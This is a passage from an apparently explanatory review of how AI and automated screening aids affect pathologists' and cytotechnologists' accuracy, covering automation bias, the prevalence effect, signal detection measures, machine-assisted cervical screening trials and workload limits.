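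Time pressure increased average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. The number of overturned judgments was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280, but under time pressure they were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the group's earlier short paper on the same experiment, adds that experts also relied more heavily on the AI in these cases. With only 19 cases in each condition, this is weak evidence. A countdown on each image is also quite different from the pressure of a full tray of slides.

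More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The researchers grouped participants into four experience brackets, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up. That would make a difference of 0.18 between the lowest and highest brackets, but only two participants were in the lowest.

Experts who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when using it relied on it more. The latter may have followed the AI because they felt confident, or felt confident because it agreed with them.

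### When the AI repeats the expert's mistake

A count of overturned judgments leaves out cases where the expert was already wrong and the AI agreed. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for these cases among the same 28 experts, using only final estimates more than five percentage points from the truth. When the AI erred in the same direction as the expert and was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate, the AI's weight in the final estimate was 0.60 and the expert's was 0.25. When the AI was more than 15 points away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Confidence averaged 3.9 out of 5 in the first situation and 3.2 in the second.

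The group interprets this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. The difference in weights is weaker evidence than it appears, because when two estimates are close together it is hard to tell which one the final answer followed. The difference in confidence may matter more in practice, since an expert who feels confirmed has little reason to look again. The researchers were surprised that time pressure weakened the link between agreement and acceptance. They suggest that hurried experts rely on the AI whether or not it agrees with them.

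Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study of physicians who judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them changed a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. In another experiment they cite, experts labelling dividing cells with AI help failed to reject many false labels the researchers had planted. This task resembles reading a gallery more than estimating percentages does, because a gallery reader also has to reject cells the software wrongly picked out.

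Shared mistakes reduce the value of having both a person and a machine. If each misses 10% of abnormal slides and their misses are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. If they miss the same slides, 10% will, and the person will feel surer of the result.

### Changed diagnoses in prostate biopsies

Studies of prostate biopsies come closer to everyday diagnosis, but they offer less detail about harm. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* that three pathologists' sensitivity for cancer rose from 74% to 90% when they used the Paige Prostate software. Syrnioti, Polónia and colleagues (2024) describe in *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology* a study by Raciti and colleagues in which pathologists read biopsies with and without AI. In "a small number of cases", they changed a correct interpretation to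 an incorrect one because the AI was wrong. This confirms that the effect occurs with real diagnoses, but pathologists' susceptibility is hard to judge without knowing how often the AI was wrong. A few changed diagnoses would be far more worrying out of ten AI errors than out of hundreds.

These pathology studies all measure what happens when a person accepts a wrong result, but none isolates cases in which the machine leaves out the important area altogether. Such cases could arise with a biopsy system described by Zhu and colleagues, in which the AI selects the 20 most suspicious regions and the pathologist can call the biopsy negative after viewing only those. The system's sensitivity was 99.2%, but a pathologist who views only the selected regions cannot catch a cancer outside them.

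### From relying on a machine to losing skill

None of these experiments shows that people lost skill by following wrong advice. People made the mistakes while using the machine, after little exposure to it. Skitka's students used the aid for just over an hour, and the pathology experts saw 20 AI estimates. The pathology experiment ended with the assisted round, so it didn't measure whether the experts' unaided estimates had changed.

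Repeated reliance could still lead to lost skill if pathologists stop working out their own figures. They could also pick up the machine's bias. If the AI tends to overestimate, a pathologist who treats its figures as the right answers may start to overestimate even when working alone. Lack of practice would probably make estimates more scattered, while learning from a biased AI would shift them in one direction.

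It is also possible that people would improve. Pathologists get little formal training in estimating tumour cells, and they rarely count the cells to check their estimates. An accurate AI could give them feedback they have never had.

Researchers could test for lost skill by turning the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues into a before-and-after test with a comparison group. Half the experts would use the AI in their routine work for several months, and then everyone would judge a second set of patches without it. These patches would have to be new, because the experts might remember the old ones. The researchers would also have to record the direction and size of each error.

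## Experiments on searching for rare abnormal cells

Researchers who retest experts on new images must choose how many are abnormal, and that choice affects the scores because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Pre-sorting changes how often a reader sees an abnormality, so readers who start using a machine may miss more or fewer abnormal slides even if their skill stays the same.

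### Cytologists and rare abnormalities

The effect became well known in 2005, when the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022).

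Professionals might be immune, since they know their material far better. Evans, Tambouret and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Prevalence of abnormalities influences cytologists' error rates in screening for cervical cancer*. They showed microscope photographs of cells to two groups of cervical screening cytologists, one in Boston and one in South Wales. In one condition half the photographs were abnormal, and in the other only 2% or 5% were.

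The Boston group missed 17% of the abnormal photographs when these were common and 30% when they were rare. The South Wales group missed 27% and 42%. The two groups' skill can't be compared from these figures, because they saw different photographs and the Welsh set may have been harder. Both groups judged whether each photograph was normal or abnormal, but the Welsh cytologists also had to point to the abnormality. It is fairer to compare the two rates within each group, which rose by 13 percentage points in Boston and 15 in South Wales when abnormal photographs were rare.

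*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), a review from Wolfe's laboratory, reports that radiologists missed more cancers but raised somewhat fewer false alarms when cancers were rare. It describes the effects in cytologists as similar, so they too seem to have raised fewer false alarms.

The training website Eurocytology cites the 2011 experiment as evidence that a low prevalence of abnormal cells "in the preparations" may reduce sensitivity. The experiment varied how many of the photographs were abnormal, but that wording could also describe a slide with only a few abnormal cells, which is a different problem.

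### Reluctance or lost ability

A reader who misses more abnormal cells may have become worse at recognising them, or may want stronger evidence before reporting anything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that the reader forms an impression of how abnormal each image looks. This impression is usually stronger for abnormal images than for normal ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the reader has to choose a threshold and report whatever exceeds it.

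The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two sets of impressions. A reader who is only guessing has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, locates the threshold. It is 0 when the threshold lies halfway between the two sets, positive when the reader is reluctant to call an image abnormal, and negative when the reader does so readily. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the formulas:

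*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) ÷ 2*

The hit rate is what doctors call sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal images that the reader calls abnormal. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

The hit rates below are those of the Boston group, but the false-alarm rates are invented.

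| Situation | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal images are common | 83% | 15% | 1.99 | 0.04 |
| They are rare, and the reader is more reluctant | 70% | 7% | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| They are rare, and the reader discriminates less well | 70% | 15% | 1.56 | 0.26 |

In the first row, z(83%) is 0.95 and z(15%) is −1.04, so d′ is 0.95 + 1.04 = 1.99. The reader in the second row misses more abnormal images but raises half as many false alarms, and can tell normal from abnormal as well as before. The reader in the third row misses just as many abnormal images as in the second, but raises no fewer false alarms than in the first. The criterion, c, also rises in the third row, because it is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two sets, which moves when the sets draw closer together. So d′ is the figure to check for lost ability.

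*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, including the experiment with cytologists. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average. The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The size of the criterion shift is uncertain, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. But Caruso and colleagues expect future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

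Rarity therefore mostly makes people reluctant to call a cell abnormal, rather than worse at telling normal from abnormal. Wolfe (2022) adds in *How one block of trials influences the next* that this change in criterion is only part of the explanation, because people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Stopping sooner can look much like reluctance in the data, because someone who examines fewer cells has fewer chances both to find an abnormal cell and to mistake a normal one for abnormal.

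Screening for rare disease aims for high sensitivity, even if false alarms increase, but rarity tends to lower readers' sensitivity. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 17 Answers to discussion questions*, which accompanies a cytopathology textbook, recommends this aim for screening and a higher threshold for patients with symptoms, among whom disease is fairly common and a false positive could lead to treatment.

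### Two piles of slides

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory receives 10,000 slides, of which 100 are abnormal. A machine puts 1,000 slides in one pile, including 95 of the abnormal ones, and the remaining 9,000 in a second pile, including the other five. Prevalence is 1% before sorting. After sorting, it is 9.5% in the first pile and about 0.06% in the second.

If the prevalence effect applies, readers will call slides in the first pile abnormal more readily, so they will miss a smaller share of the abnormal slides and raise more false alarms. In the second pile they will want stronger evidence and probably stop searching sooner, so they will miss a larger share of the five.

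At the miss rates of Wolfe's volunteers, readers would miss roughly 30 of the 100 abnormal slides before sorting (30% at a prevalence of 1%) and roughly 15 of the 95 in the first pile afterwards (16% at about 10%). Even if they also missed all five in the second pile, the total would fall from 30 to 20. Pre-sorting could therefore reduce misses overall while making them more likely for the five women whose slides the machine ranked low. If the laboratory files the second pile unread, as AutoPap's approval allows for up to a quarter of slides, it misses all five however skilled its readers are.

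With location guidance, both "piles" are on the same slide. Choosing 22 fields of view doesn't change how many slides are abnormal, but it should make abnormal cells more common in the fields the cytotechnologist looks at and rarer in the rest of the slide. Someone who searches the rest anyway has little reason to expect abnormal cells there.

All these predictions assume that readers know or can sense how common abnormalities are. Lyu and colleagues showed images of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists, without telling them how common abnormal cells were. Participants judged whether each cell was a blast cell, often a sign of leukaemia. Partway through, the share of blast cells dropped from 50% to 20%. When participants learned after every image whether they had been right, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast cell, though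 the professionals' criterion shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably.

Caruso and colleagues likewise found larger shifts in experiments with feedback after every image. They warn that such experiments may overstate the effect in workplaces where immediate feedback is rare, as it is in cervical screening. However, Lyu and colleagues point out that the cytologists in the 2011 experiment showed the effect without feedback, probably because they already knew how rare abnormalities usually are. A cytotechnologist who can see the machine's ranking has similar knowledge about each pile.

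Readers of sorted samples may also know both the rate of abnormal cells among those they see and the lower rate in the original samples. In many large hospitals, an automated analyser examines blood samples first, so the technologist sees a higher proportion of abnormal cells than the patients' samples contain, and the pathologist sees a higher proportion still. It isn't clear which rate would determine their threshold for calling a cell abnormal.

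People can also keep a threshold after the conditions that produced it have changed. Some participants judged the series with feedback first and then began a second series without feedback. Half of the next 120 images showed blast cells, but both novices and professionals kept the high threshold they had acquired when blast cells were rare.

This complicates any test for deskilling. A cytotechnologist who has spent months on the low-ranked pile and then takes an unaided test might miss many abnormal slides because of a habitual reluctance to call slides abnormal, and so look deskilled. One who has worked on the high-ranked pile might find more abnormal slides than before but also raise more false alarms, and so look improved. Researchers would have to keep the share of abnormal slides the same in both tests and compare d′, not just sensitivity.

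### When a machine marks the spot

Most experiments on machine cues imitate breast screening, where computer-aided detection software outlines suspicious areas on a mammogram. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) simplified the task to finding a letter T among Ls on a background resembling breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. They analysed results from 163 people. One group searched without cues. For another group, a red circle marked the T in 75% of the images that had one and marked an L in the other 25%. For a third group, the circle marked the T in only 25% of those images.

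The reliable circles helped overall. People who had them found 78% of the Ts, compared with 63% for people without cues. Their d′ was also higher (2.9 versus 2.1), so they weren't just readier to say yes. But when a reliable circle marked an L, they found only 42% of the Ts elsewhere in the image. People with unreliable circles found 62% then, about the same as people without cues.

Participants had evidently learned how far to trust the circles, although nobody told them how accurate the circles were. Parasuraman and colleagues had found no such difference in their much smaller simulator experiment. The newer result suggests that a good machine's omissions can do more damage than a poor one's. Moher and colleagues attribute the missed Ts to early quitting, in which a cue leads people to end the search too soon. But every image with a T also had a circle somewhere, so the experiment couldn't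 show what people do when the machine marks nothing.

Kunar's group included that case in experiments in which untrained volunteers looked for cancers in mammograms. They missed far more cancers when the cue was in the wrong place or when there was no cue. In *Low prevalence search for cancers in mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017), volunteers were also more likely to misidentify a mass if it lay outside the area the machine had marked. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), volunteers more often mistook a cancer for a harmless mass when the cue was wrong. The group has not found this effect on interpretation in all its experiments.

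The timing of the cue also matters. Kunar showed volunteers images, 10% of which contained a cancer, and compared cues that appeared with the image to cues that appeared only after an initial search. Volunteers missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first, without raising more false alarms. When they could choose whether to see the cues, they asked for them on only 34% of images.

That result favours biopsy software that waits for the pathologist's diagnosis before raising a flag. But expecting a flag may still affect the first reading. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected cues later looked at less of the image during their first search than people who had no cues. They seem to have relied on the machine to catch what they missed. A pathologist who did the same would get less practice at searching thoroughly.

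The whole image stayed in view in these experiments, so Moher's participants still found 42% of the Ts that a reliable circle failed to mark. A cytotechnologist who stops after 22 normal fields cannot find abnormal cells on the rest of the slide.

### From photographs to whole slides

A photograph narrows the search to a small area before the cytologist starts. In an ordinary search, someone who spends five minutes on a liquid-based slide with 50,000 to 70,000 cells has to cover about 200 cells a second, according to a calculation in *What can cytologists learn from 25 years of investigations in visual search?*, a review by Evered (2005). Evered worked in a Welsh cytology department and later helped run the experiment with cytologists.

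Nobody can inspect cells individually at that speed. Evered suggested that readers first glance at each whole field of view, and that features such as a cell's size or the darkness of its stain draw their eyes to particular cells. If nothing stands out, they examine some cells one by one and move on before reaching the rest. Their attention covers only about a fifth of the width of the field, or roughly ten large cells. Cytologists conventionally overlap neighbouring fields by at least a third, but Evered found no evidence for that figure. He estimated that an overlap of four-fifths would give every cell the best chance of receiving attention, but screening would take considerably longer.

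People reading whole slides can miss abnormal cells because they never look at them or because they stop searching too early. Both errors are much less likely with a photograph. If people stop searching sooner when abnormal cells are rare, experiments with photographs may understate the prevalence effect in full manual review.

The experiments may also overstate the effect because Evans, Tambouret and colleagues compared a prevalence of 50% with one of 2% or 5%, and no routine laboratory goes through such a change. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion moves further when the gap in prevalence is larger. The miss rates don't transfer to routine screening. Evered gave 5–10% as the expected rate of false negatives in screening, though it can be higher, whereas the cytologists missed between 17% and 42% of abnormal photographs. A whole slide may hold many abnormal cells, so a reader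 who overlooks one can still catch another.

Evered's review also bears on the prediction that unaided searching will decay, because he found little evidence for the common assumption that training and experience make cytologists search more efficiently. In a mammography study he cites, the most experienced readers were the fastest and most accurate, but the study concluded that training had given them more examples and clearer diagnostic criteria, not better search strategies. If that holds for slides, cytotechnologists who judge cells in 22 fields all day may keep much of their ability to search, because they stay familiar with the features that draw the eye. The disuse theory would then overestimate the loss of skill. Evered called his conclusions about cytology speculative, since hardly anyone had studied how cytologists search.

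Breast screening gives better evidence that rarity matters in daily work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, with the radiologists' consent, and spread them over many months. Radiologists also read the same cases in a laboratory session, where half the mammograms showed cancer. They missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They also had slightly fewer false positives in the clinic, but that difference could be chance, so the evidence for extra misses is stronger than the evidence for a change in criterion. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, though motivation is unlikely to explain the misses, because the radiologists should have been more careful with what they took to be real patients. Hologic's study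 also included many abnormal slides, so its readers may have missed fewer abnormalities than they would in daily work.

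## Trials and workload studies of machine-assisted cervical screening

The large trials of location guidance used mostly routine slides, so readers saw abnormalities about as rarely as they would in daily work. Each trial compared machine-assisted reading with reading by hand, but the machine-assisted results measure the combined performance of the reader and the machine. Readers could miss more disease with the machine without having lost any skill if the machine left out the abnormal cells, the microscope was awkward to use, or they worked too fast.

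### Trials that disagree

Cytyc sponsored the trial that led to American approval for the ThinPrep Imaging System, and Biscotti and colleagues published it in 2005. It involved two cytotechnologists at each of four laboratories. Kitchener and colleagues, whose Manchester trial had public funding, summarise several other comparisons. Davey and colleagues (2007) and Roberts and colleagues (2007) used split samples, in which a laboratory makes two slides from one woman's cells. A Scottish evaluation (2009) randomly assigned each sample to one method of reading.

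| Trial | Comparison | Endpoint | Result with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US approval trial | The same 9,550 slides, by hand and with the imager | Panel of three pathologists | Sensitivity for any abnormality 82.0%, against 75.6% by hand |
| Davey | 55,164 split samples: conventional smears by hand, ThinPrep slides with the imager | Biopsy when the two results differed | 1.29 more high-grade lesions per 1,000 women |
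| Roberts | 11,416 split samples: conventional smears by hand, ThinPrep slides both ways | Biopsy | Sensitivity for high-grade disease 81.1%, against 86.8% for ThinPrep slides by hand |
| Scotland | About 110,000 samples, each read one way | Grade of the cells | High-grade results in 1.45% of samples, against 1.38% by hand |
| Manchester | 48,271 slides, each read both ways | CIN2+ on biopsy | Relative sensitivity 0.92 |

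The American trial showed a clear gain in sensitivity only at the mildest threshold, atypical cells or worse. For high-grade changes or worse, sensitivity was 79.9% with the imager and 74.1% by hand, but there were only about 140 such slides, so the true difference could have been between a loss of 1 percentage point and a gain of 13. Results also varied by laboratory. For atypical cells or worse, one laboratory gained 14.4 points with the imager while another lost 2.8, though that loss could be chance. The pathologists on the panel judged only how the cells looked, so an extra atypical slide could count as a success even if the woman had no lesion.

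Davey's trial has a firmer endpoint. It found lesions in about 70 more women over the whole trial. But slide preparation and slide reading changed together, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the imager. Some of it probably came from the preparation, because the share of samples too poor to judge fell from 3.1% to 1.8%, and liquid-based cytology had already produced a similar drop in an English pilot where no machine read the slides.

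Roberts and colleagues separated the effect of the new slide preparation, ThinPrep, from that of the imager by having ThinPrep slides read both by hand and with the imager. They counted 28 false negatives on conventional smears, nine on ThinPrep slides read by hand and 14 on those read with the imager. On those counts, ThinPrep reduced false negatives and the imager may have reversed a little of that reduction, although the difference between nine and 14 is too small to be reliable.

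The Scottish researchers concluded that the imager was safe and more efficient. Random assignment makes their two groups of women comparable, but they did not use biopsies as an endpoint. They defined sensitivity as the share of abnormal slides found after rapid review and checking that the first reader had already caught, so an abnormality that every reader missed would not lower it. Sensitivity was 93.7% by hand and 91.8% with the imager.

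Before-and-after studies from single laboratories mostly favour the imager. Lozano's laboratory reported high-grade changes 38% more often after adopting it, Miller's 42% and Papillo's 54%. In Pacheco and colleagues' study, high-grade reports rose from 0.46% of slides in the first half of 2004 to 0.78% in the first half of 2005. These studies compare different women at different times, and a laboratory that installs an imager also retrains its staff and changes its stain. The increases could also simply mean that readers had become less cautious.

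Lozano's biopsy results count against the idea that readers had become less cautious. Less caution should have produced more false positives, but about 84% of women with high-grade reports had CIN2+ before the change and 83% after it. Either the readers were finding more disease or more of the women had it. Dziura and colleagues found a smaller rise in high-grade reports, 20%, and their increase in biopsy-confirmed cases could have been due to chance.

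### Manchester's 8%

Kitchener and colleagues took more care than most to make the comparison fair. In the paired group, a cytoscreener read each slide on an automated microscope without marking it. The trial coordinator then returned the slide to the laboratory's routine work, where a cytoscreener, usually a different one, read it manually. Another 24,566 slides were read only manually, so that manual readers could not assume that a slide had already had an automated reading. In the paired group, each woman's care was based on the worse of her two results.

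Among the women with CIN2+, both methods flagged 577. Manual reading alone flagged another 83, and machine-assisted reading alone flagged 31. The relative sensitivity is therefore:

*(577 + 31) ÷ (577 + 83) = 608 ÷ 660 = 0.92*

The 95% confidence interval for relative sensitivity runs from 0.89 to 0.95, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss. For CIN3 or worse, the relative sensitivity was 0.95. Kitchener and colleagues converted the 8% relative loss into an absolute loss of 6.3 percentage points by assuming that manual reading detects 79% of cases, a figure from outside their trial. They had decided beforehand that a loss of 5 points would be too much, and they recommended against adopting machine-assisted reading.

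But specificity rose slightly, from 96.8% by hand to 97.3% with the machine. If manual reading detects 79% of cases, the assisted teams were more reluctant to report an abnormality (c rose from about 0.52 to 0.66) and slightly worse at telling normal from abnormal slides (d′ fell from about 2.65 to 2.54). The fall in d′ would be larger if manual reading were more sensitive than that. The calculation also treats a chain of readers, plus an HPV test for low-grade results, as one person.

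The reluctance shows up mainly in the mildest results. The final report was low-grade changes for 4.2% of slides read with the machine and 5.5% of slides read by hand. Among HPV-positive women whose low-grade changes only the manual readers reported, about 15% turned out to have CIN2+.

### Hidden cells and overlooked cells

Reviewers checked which fields the machine had selected for 61 of the 83 lesions that machine-assisted reading had missed. They saw abnormal cells in the selected fields on 46 of those slides and none on the other 15. FocalPoint had marked six of the 15 "No Further Review", so no cytoscreener had examined any selected fields on them. In the other nine cases, the machine chose the wrong fields on a slide that someone then read.

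Most of the 22 unreviewed slides were FocalPoint slides. The laboratory had already signed them out on the system, and this blocked access to their fields. The result is therefore better supported for the ThinPrep imager. Halford and colleagues found much the same in their study of that imager. In 31 of 37 missed cases, abnormal cells appeared in the selected fields, usually in only five of the 22.

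Cytyc had tested the imager's choice of fields more directly, on 33 slides with cancer or a precursor of glandular cancer. Some held only five to 20 cancer cells. Cytotechnologists who looked only at the 22 fields the imager chose found something abnormal on every slide. This is good evidence about the imager's choice of fields, but weaker evidence about how readers would do in routine work, where cancer is rare.

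Kitchener and colleagues called the 46 cases errors of interpretation, but some of them look more like failures to find the cells. When the reviewers went back to 39 misread slides to work out what had gone wrong, they found these main causes:

- The fields held too few cells on nine slides.
- The abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field on seven.
- The cells formed dark, crowded clusters on six.
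- The reviewers could find no reason for the error on nine.

A cytoscreener who overlooks a cell at the edge of a field may have been able to interpret it. In full manual review, neighbouring fields overlap, so a cell at the edge of one view moves towards the centre of the next, but the machine's fields are fixed. The reviewers also thought that cytoscreeners found difficult cells harder to judge without comparing them with the rest of the slide. Both problems come from how the machine presents the slide, and either could cause misses on a cytoscreener's first day using it.

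The review can't establish whether people interpret cells worse when they use the machine. It classed all 31 lesions that manual readers had missed as misinterpretations because a manual reader can view the whole slide, but some of those readers may never have looked at the abnormal cells.

Kitchener and colleagues also checked when the disagreements occurred and found them spread evenly over the three years. They took this as evidence that the extra misses were not due to inexperience with the new equipment. It is also weak evidence against a rapid loss of skill, which should have made misses more frequent over time. But for most of the trial, the cytoscreeners who used the machines also read slides by hand, usually on the same day, so they would be expected to keep their skill even if disuse erodes it.

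Of the slides it ranked, FocalPoint cleared 22% as "No Further Review", a step that does not depend on a reader's skill. Ten of the 321 women with CIN2+ in that analysis had slides in this group, or two of 222 when the analysis included only routine samples. Cytoscreeners still checked the cleared slides quickly, and the worst lesion among the slides they flagged was CIN1. Kitchener and colleagues thought the clearing was reliable enough to study further as a way to save time. But these figures would not include a lesion that both FocalPoint and the manual reader missed.

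### What the cytoscreeners thought

The five cytoscreeners who did the machine-assisted reading filled in a questionnaire after nearly three years. Four preferred manual reading and one had no preference. All five strongly agreed that the machines made their work more monotonous, and four found it easier to concentrate when reading manually. Three found machine-assisted work less challenging and two found it more challenging.

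All five cytoscreeners reported physical discomfort with the ThinPrep imager, while only one did with FocalPoint. They described noise, sore backs, tired eyes and a heavy microscope that they could not adjust. Four felt motion sick when the imager moved the whole slide past them for a full review, and one said this was probably the worst thing about it. Cytoscreeners had to do that review whenever they marked a suspicious field, so the discomfort gave them a reason not to mark one. Nobody measured whether it affected their decisions. Discomfort is unlikely to explain the whole loss of sensitivity, because FocalPoint's relative sensitivity on routine samples was no better, at 0.90 compared with 0.92 for the imager. The imager's makers later modified the microscope.

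One cytoscreener wanted continuing training that would show staff whether they were making mistakes, and suggested going over disagreements between the manual and assisted readings as they arose. The trial protocol did not allow this, so the cytoscreeners did not get feedback that might have improved their reading.

Five people from one laboratory do not represent the profession, and they had little reason to welcome a machine that could reduce the number of jobs. Kitchener and colleagues calculated that a laboratory reading 80,000 slides a year would need six cytoscreeners with the machines and eight or nine without them.

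That estimate comes from a 60–80% rise in output. Cytoscreeners did first readings of 66 to 75 slides a day with the machines and 40 to 42 by hand. The time per slide varied with the method of measurement. Timed observations gave 1.3 to 1.6 minutes with a machine and 5.3 by hand, while the cytoscreeners' daily records gave about 3 minutes with a machine and 6.4 to 7 by hand. The records are probably closer to ordinary work, since they include delays that timed observations miss. Despite the time saved, detecting a case of CIN2+ cost about the same with the machines (£2,892) as by hand (£2,838).

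### Three cytotechnologists work faster

Speed alone could explain some of the misses. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (2010), at an Indianapolis laboratory that used the ThinPrep imager for all its cervical slides. They chose three cytotechnologists with 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience and freed them from all other duties, including checking patient records, which normally took about a minute per slide.

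The study lasted eight weeks and covered 9,667 slides. For three weeks the cytotechnologists worked at their usual pace. For the next three they worked as fast as they felt was safe. In the last two weeks, each tried to meet a personal target about 15% above their average for the previous three weeks, although the researchers stressed that this was not a quota. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

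| | Usual pace | Fastest pace | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 0.31 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | not given |
| Slides given full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% | below 0.001 |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | below 0.001 |
| Atypical cells | 6.7% | 4.9% | below 0.001 |
| Low-grade changes | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.0 |
| High-grade changes | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.37 |
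| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% | 0.08 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the change of pace had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the changes in high-grade findings and missed slides, the outcomes that matter most to patients, were not significant. Elsheikh and colleagues argue that rescreening catches only about 30% of errors, and that the rise in missed slides becomes significant if they triple the number of misses to account for this. Rescreening probably did overlook many errors, but tripling a count doesn't add evidence, so the p-value should be based on the 32 misses they observed in the two phases.

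Even the main result is less secure than its p-value suggests, because the paper gives conflicting counts of abnormal slides for the fastest phase. The individual counts add up to 267 out of 3,107 slides, or 8.6%. A fall from 10.4% to that rate would still be unlikely to arise by chance (p of about 0.02). But the paper's summary lists 300 abnormal slides, or 9.7%, and a fall of that size could easily be chance.

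The cytotechnologists' accounts in interviews four days later make a real effect more believable. They said they had stopped glancing beyond the 22 fields, though the laboratory normally encouraged it, and had ignored subtle signs that would usually have made them review the whole slide. Two used timers to keep up their pace. They no longer showed difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long. They felt guilty about thinking less about the patients, and occasionally could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. None thought they could work like this routinely.

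They also said that they had raised their threshold for calling cells atypical. HPV tests support this, since the share of slides called atypical that tested positive rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, as expected if they were leaving out the more doubtful ones. Their accuracy seems to have changed because they searched less and became more reluctant to report abnormalities, both within weeks. Losing a skill learned over years would probably take longer. The researchers could have checked by adding a fourth phase at the original pace. If the abnormal rate had returned to about 10%, speed alone could have explained the change.

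The second phase suggests that people are poor judges of their own safe speed. The fastest of the three cytotechnologists went from 98 to 121 slides a day while supposedly working at a pace that felt safe, and that person's abnormal rate fell from 11.7% to 8.2%. Another's rate rose in the same phase, so speed does not affect everyone equally. The study had only three participants and no comparison group working at a steady pace, so it can't show how common either response is.

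Elsheikh later described a study by Levi and colleagues that repeated the design with FocalPoint and three cytotechnologists at another laboratory. The cytotechnologists' output rose from 77 to 114 slides a day. Full manual review fell from 38% to 19% of slides, and abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. Missed slides rose from 1% to 6.9%, and this time the increase was statistically significant. The two studies together cover only six people, but the same pattern appeared with a different machine.

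Speed may also help explain why the Manchester result was worse than the American ones. The Manchester cytoscreeners read 19 or 20 slides an hour, while the Indianapolis cytotechnologists averaged 12 at their usual pace and 16 at their fastest. Manchester's daily counts, 66 to 75 slides, were lower than anyone's in Indianapolis, but its cytoscreeners spent only about three hours a day on first readings. The two laboratories measured time differently, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason to distrust daily figures when people screen for different numbers of hours.

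### How many slides a day

American workload limits have the same weakness. A cytotechnologist may read at most 100 liquid-based slides a day by hand. When the FDA approved the ThinPrep imager in 2003, it allowed 200 slides in a workday of at least eight hours, of which no more than 100 could be full manual reviews. The limit for the BD FocalPoint GS was 170.

Nobody in Cytyc's trial showed that they could keep up the highest reported average, 230 slides a day. That figure came from a cytotechnologist who read about 120 slides a day in 4.2 hours of screening. The company scaled the count up to eight hours without allowing for fatigue or breaks. At the laboratory where staff did screen for nearly eight hours, the average was 109 slides a day.

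Elsheikh calculated that a cytotechnologist screening 200 slides in an eight-hour day would have 144 seconds per slide. Handling the glass and using the computer take about 91 of those seconds, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides a day, the cytotechnologist has almost nine seconds per field.

In 2010 the FDA issued an alert on how to count. A slide on which the cytotechnologist looks only at the selected fields counts as half a slide. One that gets a full manual review without the machine counts as one, and one that gets both counts as one and a half. The total may not exceed 100. The alert also warned laboratories never to treat the limit as a target. For slides that all go through the imager, the rule comes to:

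*counted workload = number of slides × (0.5 + share given full manual review)*

By this count, the Indianapolis cytotechnologists had a workload of about 66 at their usual pace and 83 at their fastest. If their accuracy did fall, it fell at workloads well within the legal limit.

The rule also gives cytotechnologists an incentive to skip full reviews, because those who do fewer can read more slides. Someone who reviews 25% of slides in full reaches the limit at 133 slides, while someone who reviews 3% in full, the rate an Irish laboratory reported, could read 188. Cytotechnologists who do fewer full reviews also get less practice at searching whole slides.

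An American Society of Cytopathology task force chaired by Elsheikh recommended stricter standards in September 2011. It said a laboratory should average no more than 70 counted slides per cytotechnologist per day, equivalent to 100 slides with 20 given a full manual review. At least 15% of slides should get a full manual review, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. Nobody should screen cervical slides for more than seven hours a day, and future studies should report the hours actually worked. Three other professional societies endorsed the recommendations, but as of early 2012 the legal limit was still 100 slides by the FDA's count.

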